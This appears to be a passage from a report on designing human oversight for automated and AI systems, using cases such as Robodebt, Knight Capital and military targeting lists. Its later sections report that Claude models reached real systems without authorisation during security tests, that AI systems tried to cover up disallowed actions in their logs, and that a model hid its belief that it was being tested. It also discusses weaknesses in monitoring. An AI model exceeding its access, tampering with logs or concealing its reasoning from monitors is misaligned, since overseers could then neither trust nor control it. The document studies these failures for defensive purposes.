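Supervisors who watch only a system's overall performance are especially likely to miss hidden errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this kind of review reveals harm to individuals late. Watching single actions helps only if some signal separates bad actions from merely unusual ones.

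The ratings below are judgments about each system as people used it in the case described. A property rated "high" could allow serious harm by itself, and one rated "low" made little difference.

| Case | Little time | Irreversible effects | Correlated failure | Unreliable communications | Hidden errors | No way to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | Medium: commands run in seconds but could wait | Low: under 1% of sampled actions looked irreversible | Medium: one model, but separate projects | Low: agent and user share a computer | High: a command's text may not reveal its effect | Medium: the user can object, her customers can't |
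| Robotaxis | Medium: a stopped car can wait, a moving one can't | Medium: most delays end, but one held up an ambulance | High: same software, same dark signals | Medium: links worked, but answers came late | Low: a stalled car is obvious | Medium: dispatchers could phone but waited on hold |
| Spain's grid | High: 84 seconds to a full blackout | Medium: power returned within 16 hours | High: each disconnection made others likelier | Medium: operators couldn't see most rooftop solar | Medium: bad settings were hidden, the blackout wasn't | High: customers had no time to react |
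| Drones without a link | Medium: a long flight, but a late choice of target | High: people die | Medium: a group shares its code and its mistakes | High: no contact after launch | High: no video, and often little wreckage | High: victims get no warning |
| Target lists | Low: planned strikes could wait | High: people die | High: one system marked tens of thousands | Low: approval came before launch | High: the correction sat in another database | High: people on a list never see it |
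| Robodebt | Low: another month would have hurt nobody | Medium: refunds repaid money, not lives | High: one formula misjudged everyone with uneven earnings | Low: staff could always reach the software | High: each debt looked like a private dispute | High: letters went astray and hid the calculation |
| AI-drafted awards | Low: the arbitrator has days | Medium: only money, but awards bind | Medium: one model drafts every award | Low: the arbitrator has the whole file | High: the parties never see the draft | Medium: parties consent but can hardly appeal |
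| Auto GCAS | High: about 1.5 seconds remain | High: a crash can kill | Medium: one power fault can disable display and backup | Low: it needs no outside link | Medium: false navigation data can look normal | Low: a conscious pilot can override it |

### Different routes to harm

Weapons are exposed mainly because nobody can undo a death. With a drone that has no radio link, there is the further problem that nobody can contact it. Target lists are vulnerable because a false entry looks like a true one, and the people who could correct it, such as the parents at a school, never learn that the school is listed.

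Infrastructure is exposed because its systems act quickly and can fail together. Errors are usually obvious afterwards and most of the damage is temporary, but it affects many people at once. Sharma and Pursiainen also describe electricity and digital networks as hubs from which failures spread to other sectors. San Francisco's robotaxis stalled because a substation had caught fire, so part of their exposure came from the grid, and a rating that considers only one sector would miss it.

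Legal and welfare decisions seldom have to be fast, but they are exposed because an agency can repeat the same hidden mistake thousands of times and the people it harms have little power to contest it. Volume multiplies the effect of the six properties. People's ability to object depends more on law than on technology. France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 requires agencies to tell people when a decision was automated and to let them appeal to a human reviewer, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026). This is a real improvement on sending people a letter that doesn't explain how the decision was calculated.

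### Whether the sectors can be ranked

If each "high" counts for two points and each "medium" for one, drones without a link rank first with 10, followed by Spain's grid with 9, target lists with 8 and Robodebt with 7. Robotaxis and Auto GCAS score 6 each, and coding agents and arbitration score 5 each.

These totals mean very little because some properties make others irrelevant. A drone's 20-minute flight doesn't help a commander who can't contact it, and a perfect link to Spain's relays would not have helped an operator who had one second to use it.

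A more cautious method ranks one case above another only if it rates at least as high on all six properties and higher on at least one. The result holds whatever weight each property gets, but the method orders only six of the 28 possible pairs. Target lists rank above Robodebt, and both rank above arbitration. The grid ranks above robotaxis, and drones without a link rank above coding agents and arbitration. The method doesn't settle whether drones are more exposed than the grid, the comparison a government would probably care about most. Even these six rankings depend on the ratings. If the arbitrator's five business days counted as "medium", Robodebt and target lists would no longer rank above arbitration.

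The properties also don't measure how many people an event affects or how badly. The next table uses invented weights of 1 for a day without power and 100 for a false debt. It excludes any deaths connected with the blackout or Robodebt.

| Event | People affected | Total if a death counts as 100,000 | Total if a death counts as 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iberian blackout | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million |
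| Robodebt | 433,000 | 43.3 million | 43.3 million |
| School in Minab | 150 killed | 15 million | 150 million |
| Drone in Zaporizhzhia | 3 killed | 0.3 million | 3 million |

Minab moves from third place to first if a death counts ten times as much. It overtakes the blackout once a death counts as more than about 333,000 days without power (50 million ÷ 150). Robodebt overtakes the blackout once a false debt counts as more than about 115 days without power. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a death or a false debt should count for more or less than these amounts.

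These are single events, and a sector's exposure also depends on how often such events happen. The blackout was the first of its kind in Europe, but an army may launch drones every night. At the higher weight, 17 strikes like the one in Zaporizhzhia would do as much harm as the blackout.

A single ranking of sectors therefore cannot be defended as fact. It can still be useful for a particular decision, such as where a regulator should send its few inspectors, as long as the regulator publishes the weights it used. Ranking is also easier within one sector, where the harms are more alike. For example, Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) sorts electric utilities' uses of AI into four levels of consequence, from low to highest.

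Researchers who study how organisations adopt AI have had the same difficulty. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) replaces a five-level scale from earlier work by two of the researchers with eight separate dimensions, because the single scale hid important differences.

### Medicine and finance

The scheme should also work for sectors it was not based on, such as medicine, where exposure differs by task. An infusion pump resembles Auto GCAS, since a wrong dose may do permanent harm within minutes. Software that helps to diagnose skin cancer is more like a target list. There is usually time to think, but the harm may be permanent, one flawed model may serve many hospitals, and a wrong answer can look convincing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong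 answer. Patients are better placed than people on a target list because they can ask for a second opinion if they know they need one.

Medical uses of AI are already common in government. The US Department of Veterans Affairs reported 166 AI uses that support health and medical services, 45% of its total, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*.

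Finance splits in a similar way. Automated trading resembles the grid because programs react to one another's prices faster than a trader can read them. Credit scoring resembles Robodebt because it involves many small decisions, made for reasons the applicant can't see. Finance generally rates lower on irreversibility because money is easier to return than a life, although a refund may come too late for a family that has lost its home.

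The scheme therefore works better for rating tasks than sectors. Medicine, finance and, strictly speaking, war are each too broad for one row of the table.

### From approving actions to monitoring them

Exposure rises when people stop approving each action and instead monitor a system that acts on its own. Evidence of how far this shift has gone is uneven. In March and April 2026, Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners from sectors including energy, defence, banking and government. Nearly all described human approval as the current default, and many expected a move to monitoring. An engineering lead at a retail bank said the bank requires a human in the loop for every AI system. But the study concerns generative AI in software development and products, and one bank is limited evidence about finance as a whole.

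S&P Global (2026) surveyed staff at utilities and oil and gas companies about AI projects funded in the previous year. About a quarter of the projects were meant to be fully autonomous, and another quarter were meant to let AI act by itself under predefined conditions. These were targets, and companies had terminated 34% of the AI projects they began that year. The survey also covers office work such as summarising documents, so it doesn't show what happens in control rooms.

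In grid operations, people still seem to approve decisions. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes AI agents that his software company, OATI, built for California's grid operator. Every night, the agents need less than eight minutes to analyse more than 500 requests to take equipment out of service, and human reviewers make the final decisions. The operator receives about 700 new requests a day and spends some 40 hours of staff time on them, or about three and a half minutes per request. That could be enough for a routine request, but Khuhro, whose company sells the product, doesn't report how often reviewers disagree with the agents.

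Managers from three other American utilities also want people to validate AI's output, according to T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption*. The samples are tiny. *Understanding AI Adoption in the Power Industry* (Lee and Hernandez-Mejia, 2026) draws on a survey of seven utilities and five manufacturers, and on interviews at two utilities. At one of those two, more than 60% of staff call themselves beginners with AI, which leaves them poorly prepared to monitor it.

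In defence, plans for greater autonomy are clearer than current practice. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's April targeting doctrine describes a current arrangement in which people initiate actions and a future one in which AI initiates them while people monitor. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The US Army has since ordered faster fielding of autonomous fires (weapons such as artillery and missiles) by the 2028 fiscal year, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets.

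Officers may accept such a change. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* (Turunen and Keinonen) surveyed 134 Finnish officers on a general staff course in 2023 and 2025. They strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as a human stayed on the loop. The 2025 group was keener to use AI widely, partly because they thought limits would give an adversary the advantage. But these are the opinions of officers in a country at peace. A defence software architect told Bosch and colleagues that the law, more than the technology, currently keeps people responsible for lethal decisions, and that the law would change quickly in a war.

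The Cipher Brief's *Human vs machine operational realities from Ukraine's frontline* calls the debate over human control "overwhelmingly normative rather than empirical", though front-line evidence would be more valuable. It warns that an army's safeguards may exist only in name once there are more targets than operators can review.

Public bodies face a similar temptation to relax oversight. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that general-purpose AI can deliver the promised automation only to the extent that people relax their oversight, because proper review takes the time and expertise the software was meant to save. This is slightly overstated, since checking an answer is sometimes much quicker than producing it. But the warning is fair for intelligence analysis, where checking may mean rereading all the sources.

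It is largely unknown how many government agencies automate decisions. In October 2025 Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to do so. GovTech Review's *APS disclosure of automated decision-making could be improved* reports that four disclosed that they automated decisions and two more probably did. The review could not determine whether the other 17 did.

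The United States publishes more, but its inventory counts uses of AI and doesn't measure how well people review them. GovExec (2026) reports 445 "high-impact" uses for 2025. Agencies had to apply minimum safeguards to such uses by April 2026 or stop them. Around that time, some agencies removed the label from certain entries, according to FedScoop. Some of those changes may have been justified, but they make the total an unreliable guide to exposure.

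Asking organisations directly can also undercount automated decisions, because many don't recognise theirs as automated. The ombudsman in New South Wales found that agencies sometimes wrongly assume a decision isn't automated if a person is involved at some point in the process, according to iTnews' *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector*. Britain's data protection regulator found the same confusion in recruitment when it spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* quotes its conclusion that many were probably making solely automated decisions, with no meaningful human involvement.

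## Building oversight into the system

An employer that doesn't realise its software is making decisions by itself has no reason to build safeguards around it. The employer first needs a clear description of who does the work and who oversees it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for such a description, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar on human oversight.

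### Separating the task from its oversight

The framework has two layers. The task layer is the work itself, including the AI system, anyone who uses it, and the organisation's rules and deadlines. The oversight layer exists to reduce the risks of that work, and has its own people, tools and organisation. In a hospital that uses AI to detect bleeding in brain scans, the emergency doctor who acts on the AI's result belongs to the task layer. The senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and the safety officer who watches for falling accuracy belong to the oversight layer. One person can have a role in both layers.

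Gaube and colleagues count stopping an action before it does harm as "oversight", so they use the term more broadly than Manheim and Homewood do. Real-time oversight corrects or halts single outputs. Systemic oversight examines many outputs together and leads to retraining or redesign, while compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

At each of these levels, the framework separates monitoring from intervention. Monitoring succeeds only if the right information reaches the overseer and she notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention succeeds only if she has the authority and skill to act, and some available action would help. The two fail in different ways and need different repairs. The people who approved the strike on Minab could have taken the school off the list, but they didn't have the analyst's note about it. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who warned her managers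 about Robodebt, had the information but no power to stop the scheme, so better data would have made no difference.

The researchers also wrote a template for documenting oversight and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The examples suggest that the template helps people think, but not yet that it reduces harm. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time human oversight may be infeasible where many AI models interact. In such systems, software and hardware have to do most of the real-time oversight.

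### Nine mechanisms, in the order in which they act

| Mechanism | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Actions the system should never take | Harm within the limits | Some legitimate work needs another route |
| Automatic check | Single actions that look wrong | Harmful actions that look normal | False blocks, and a second system to maintain |
| Caps on rate and total effect | Runaway repetition | Slow harm that stays below the cap | Interruptions on busy days |
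| Escalation | Cases the system marks as doubtful | Confident mistakes | Staff who are idle on ordinary days |
| Safe fallback | Requests that nobody answers in time | Harm from many fallbacks at once | Delay, or money paid out wrongly |
| Independent stop | A system that doesn't respond to commands | Harm already done | Lost service, and time for rehearsals |
| Tamper-resistant logs | Later changes to the record | Facts that nobody recorded | Storage and protection of private data |
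| Sampled audit | Common errors, even without complaints | Rare errors | Reviewers' time |
| Appeal | Errors that the affected person can recognise | People who never hear of the decision or give up | Staff to hear appeals, and delay |

### Limits and checks on single actions

An operating limit works best when something other than the AI enforces it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left the test environment connected, so the limit existed only in the instructions. Blocking the connection would have kept the models offline whether or not they treated the test as a simulation, and an engineer could have checked the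 block beforehand by trying to load a web page. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, the EU AI Act calls for operating limits, where relevant, that are built in so that the system cannot override them.

Limits on what a system may do take little effort to run, but they block useful actions along with harmful ones. If a bank bars its fraud software from ever freezing a whole account, the software can't do so even when a thief is emptying one at three in the morning.

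An automatic check can be more selective because it considers the particular action. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Claude Code's check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. But it also blocks some harmless actions. Even at the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured for the original version, an agent that takes 1,000 ordinary actions a day would have four of them blocked. A check on single actions also can't detect when individually acceptable actions add up to harm, which is how the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012.

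### Knight Capital and the missing cap

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the loss, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of them. The new code reused an on-off setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 without deleting it, so on the eighth server the setting still turned it on. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop sending them when they added up to the full amount. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the code that kept count and had not retested Power Peg afterwards.

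On 1 August the eighth server began sending orders and didn't stop. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own.

Most of these trades would have looked ordinary individually. Comparing the orders leaving the servers with those coming in would have exposed the problem, but Knight had no such check. The account where the stray positions collected had a $2 million limit, but nothing blocked new orders when the account exceeded it. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second ($6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds). At that rate, an automatic block at $2 million would have acted within a second, whereas about $740 million would have built up if a person had taken five minutes to recognise the problem and disconnect the servers.

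Senior staff saw the account filling up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team then tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight Capital's trading losses pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC (2013) said its case against Knight was its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

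Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build a cap. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

It is hard to set a cap low enough to prevent a lot of harm but high enough to allow legitimate work on a busy day. A cap on the rate also needs a cap on the total, because a limit of 100 benefit refusals a day still allows 2,100 in a month of 21 working days. Neither cap helps when managers want the harmful volume. The department behind Robodebt had planned its surge in notices and would have set any cap above it.

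### Escalation, fallback and stopping

Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Escalation works only if the system holds the action and passes it to a particular person who has time to decide.

The queue arithmetic for robotaxis showed why staffing for an average day isn't enough. At a benefits agency, a surge might follow a change in the law. Suppose the agency's AI processes 10,000 claims a month and normally passes 5% of them to staff, who spend ten minutes on each. Those reviews take about 83 hours a month. If a new rule lowers the AI's confidence so that it passes on 30% of claims, they take 500 hours. The agency can train other employees to help during a surge, or apply one ruling to every claim that raises the same question, as Waymo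 now does with dark traffic signals.

Even a well-staffed review team will sometimes be late, so designers have to decide what happens in the meantime. An agency could keep paying an existing benefit until somebody has reviewed the decision to end it. If the AI made 1,500 adverse decisions a month and the reviewers were unavailable for a week, about 350 decisions would wait. At a hypothetical $300 a week each, continued payments would cost at most $105,000, and some of the recipients would turn out to be entitled to the money. New claimants have no payment to continue, so they would need something like a small advance. After the events in San Francisco and Spain, designers should also test what happens when every unit uses its fallback at once.

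An emergency stop has to work even when the software is faulty, so it can't depend on the software responding to a command. Cutting the system's network connection or its access to the payment system works regardless. Knight's staff looked for the cause while the orders continued, and the SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It would have been better to disconnect as soon as the positions passed a fixed threshold and look for the cause afterwards.

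Staff should rehearse stopping the system, because someone who has never done it may hesitate over the lost revenue. Sharma and Pursiainen point to ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 international specification that emphasises transferring control and verifying the transfer. But a stop command cannot reach a drone that has no radio link, and when the system controlling an aircraft or a power grid is stopped, another tested controller has to take over.

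### Logs, audits and appeals

A log lets people reconstruct what a system did. The system should not be able to edit its own log, since *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026, Anthropic) reports that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions. A common protection is to add to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recalculate all the later codes, and the new codes will not match a copy of the latest code stored elsewhere.

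Anthropic had kept the transcripts of its security tests, so in August it could still discover an incident from January. But a log is useful only if it contains the relevant facts. A complete archive of signed arbitration awards would not show whether the arbitrators had read the drafts. Logs of benefit claims also contain medical and financial details, which an agency has to pay to protect.

Somebody also has to read the log. Checking a random sample of entries takes much less work than a full review and can expose a fault that nobody has complained about. It might well have exposed the unlawful cancellations of Australian jobseekers' payments.

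An appeal can bring in facts that may not be in any file. The fruit picker in the Robodebt example knows exactly which weeks she worked. But a successful appeal may correct only one case, as it did under Robodebt. An agency can instead treat each successful appeal as a sign of a possible fault in the system and search the log for similar decisions. To protect people who don't appeal, it has to review adverse decisions without waiting for an objection.

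### Reviewing 10,000 benefit decisions

Suppose again that an agency's AI decides 10,000 benefit claims a month, 1,500 of them against the claimant. A review takes ten minutes, and each reviewer has 130 hours a month for reviews.

| What people review | Decisions | Hours a month | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 1,667 | 13 |
| Adverse decisions only | 1,500 | 250 | 2 |
| Adverse decisions and 299 random others | 1,799 | 300 | 3 |

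The third plan needs less than a fifth of the hours of a full review. A person approves every adverse decision before it takes effect, because a mistake could leave someone without money for food. Reviewers also check a random sample of 299 of the 8,500 favourable decisions afterwards, because the AI may have awarded too little, or so much that the agency later demands some of it back.

The number 299 comes from a short calculation. If a share p of the favourable decisions is wrong, a randomly chosen one is right with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is therefore:

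1 − (1 − p)^n

For this to be at least 95%, (1 − p)^n must be no more than 0.05. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, then:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

The agency therefore needs 299 decisions. The sample grows quickly as errors become rarer.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Sample for a 95% chance of at least one error | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 |
| 1% | 299 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 |

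The agency can look for rarer errors by combining its monthly samples instead of reviewing 2,995 decisions every month. Twelve monthly samples add up to 3,588 decisions, which have a 97% chance of including an error that occurs once in a thousand decisions, provided that the rate stays the same all year.

At a 1% error rate, 85 of the month's favourable decisions are wrong, and the sample will contain about three of them. Correcting those three is less useful than learning why they were wrong. Software tends to repeat its mistakes, so once reviewers know the causes, the agency can search its log for the others.

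A random sample often misses faults that affect small groups. If a fault affects only ten of the 8,500 people, the sample has about a 30% chance of including any of them. The agency should therefore draw extra cases from groups with unusual circumstances, such as people with several employers.

The ten-minute review time is also an assumption. If each adverse decision needed half an hour, the plan would take 800 hours and seven reviewers. That is still less than half the time it would take to review every decision for ten minutes, and probably a better use of reviewers' time.

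The agency might also cap adverse decisions at 110 per working day. The AI makes about 71 a day, so chance variation alone would almost never reach the cap. If a fault made the AI refuse everyone, it would hit the cap within two hours of an eight-hour day. Without the cap, the reviewers would face 476 refusals a day and would soon be under pressure to approve them unread.

### Planted errors

The calculation assumes that a reviewer who sees an error recognises it. If she recognises only a share d of them, the chance of finding at least one becomes:

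1 − (1 − p × d)^n

When 1% of decisions are wrong, an auditor who reviews a sample of 299 and recognises every error in it has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The chance drops to 78% if she recognises half of the errors, and to 33% if she recognises only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that the coding testers refused. An audit that finds no errors can therefore mean either that the AI is doing well or that the auditor isn't reading carefully.

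The agency can tell these apart by planting errors. It takes old decisions it knows were wrong, such as those overturned on appeal, removes the personal details and mixes them in with the real cases. The reviewers know that some cases are planted but not which ones. The software must keep the planted cases out of the payment system so that a missed error can't affect a real person.

If the agency plants 50 wrong refusals a month, they add about eight hours of work. With three reviewers, each then handles about 29 cases a day, which takes just under five hours and leaves time for breaks and difficult cases.

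Suppose the reviewers catch 40 of the 50 planted cases, or 80%. If they also find 32 real errors among the 1,500 adverse decisions, the true number is probably about 40, which means about eight people have wrongly lost their benefits despite the review. Because the sample is small, the real detection rate could plausibly be from 66% to 90%, and the number of missed errors could be from about four to 16. The estimate becomes more precise as monthly results accumulate.

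Planted errors should be about as hard to spot as real ones. If they are all obvious, the reviewers will look better than they are. The agency should also plant correct refusals and count how many the reviewers wrongly overturn. The method's main weakness is that the agency can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about. Before anyone had questioned income averaging, nobody would have thought to plant an averaged debt as an error.

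### Who checks the checker

Any of these mechanisms can fail, including the automatic checks. If the layers fail for different reasons and the last one is simple enough to test thoroughly, the system doesn't need an endless series of checks, which would be impossible anyway.

A second reviewer adds little when it tends to miss the same actions as the first, as the experiment with Claude Code's testers showed. Two language models trained on similar data are likely to share some blind spots.

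Checks that are designed independently are less likely to fail in the same way. One checker could read the text of a command while another examines its effects in an isolated copy of the system, as Caper does. A welfare agency could back up a learned model with fixed rules written by a lawyer. This costs more because separate people have to build and maintain each part. The parts may also still rely on the same faulty data, as the reviewers did in Minab.

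Hard limits are useful as a last layer because they don't depend on recognising what has gone wrong. A working $2 million block would have stopped Knight's orders without any information about Power Peg. Run-time assurance applies the same principle. Sharma and Pursiainen also cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers the use of non-AI safety functions with AI-controlled equipment.

Even a simple check can stop working without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points to an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological risks, which the company did not notice at the time. A check that blocks nothing looks the same whether it is broken or there is nothing to block. Engineers can tell which by sending it planted examples every day. When an AI grades another AI's answers, Anthropic recommends comparing its grades with those of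 human experts and reporting the statistical uncertainty, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

Anthropic's search for its security-test incidents shows how a second check can find what the first missed. The company first used an AI-led search to identify about 141,000 transcripts, scanned them, and found three incidents. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, the outside evaluator, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The result is reassuring, but Claude was looking for misconduct by other Claude models and may share their blind spots.

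### Outside review of an AI developer

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its safety. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend (misalignment). It rates the risk as low, up from very low in the previous report. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so its review can hardly count as independent.

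In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

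If a system is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, each improvement in its abilities makes it less safe unless the safeguards improve too. A benefits agency would face a small version of this problem if its AI did well at approving claims and managers then let it stop people's benefits.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. Anthropic has since said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access.

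Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objects that such access still depends on company policy and gives reviewers far less independence than bank examiners have. For another report, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors.

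A regulator can require more, such as an independent review. Under its settlement with the SEC, Knight had to pay for an independent consultant acceptable to the SEC's staff and give the consultant access to its files and employees. The consultant had to send the final report to the SEC and Knight at the same time, so Knight could not edit it first.

### Monitoring a model's internal activity

Most monitoring of AI models relies on what they write, including their written reasoning. When Lindsey announced the new priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team on 3 December 2026, he warned that this monitoring may catch less in future because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team, which studies what happens inside models, now concentrates more on safety work that could have an effect immediately or within 18 months.

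One approach is to translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe the activity in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description probably captures much of the relevant information. When Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

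Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. They are still worth having as an extra layer because they may catch problems that a monitor reading only text would miss. A benefits agency that rents a model over the internet usually can't see the model's internal activity, so it would depend on the supplier for this monitoring. The agency can set limits and caps, audit decisions and plant errors itself, whichever model it uses.
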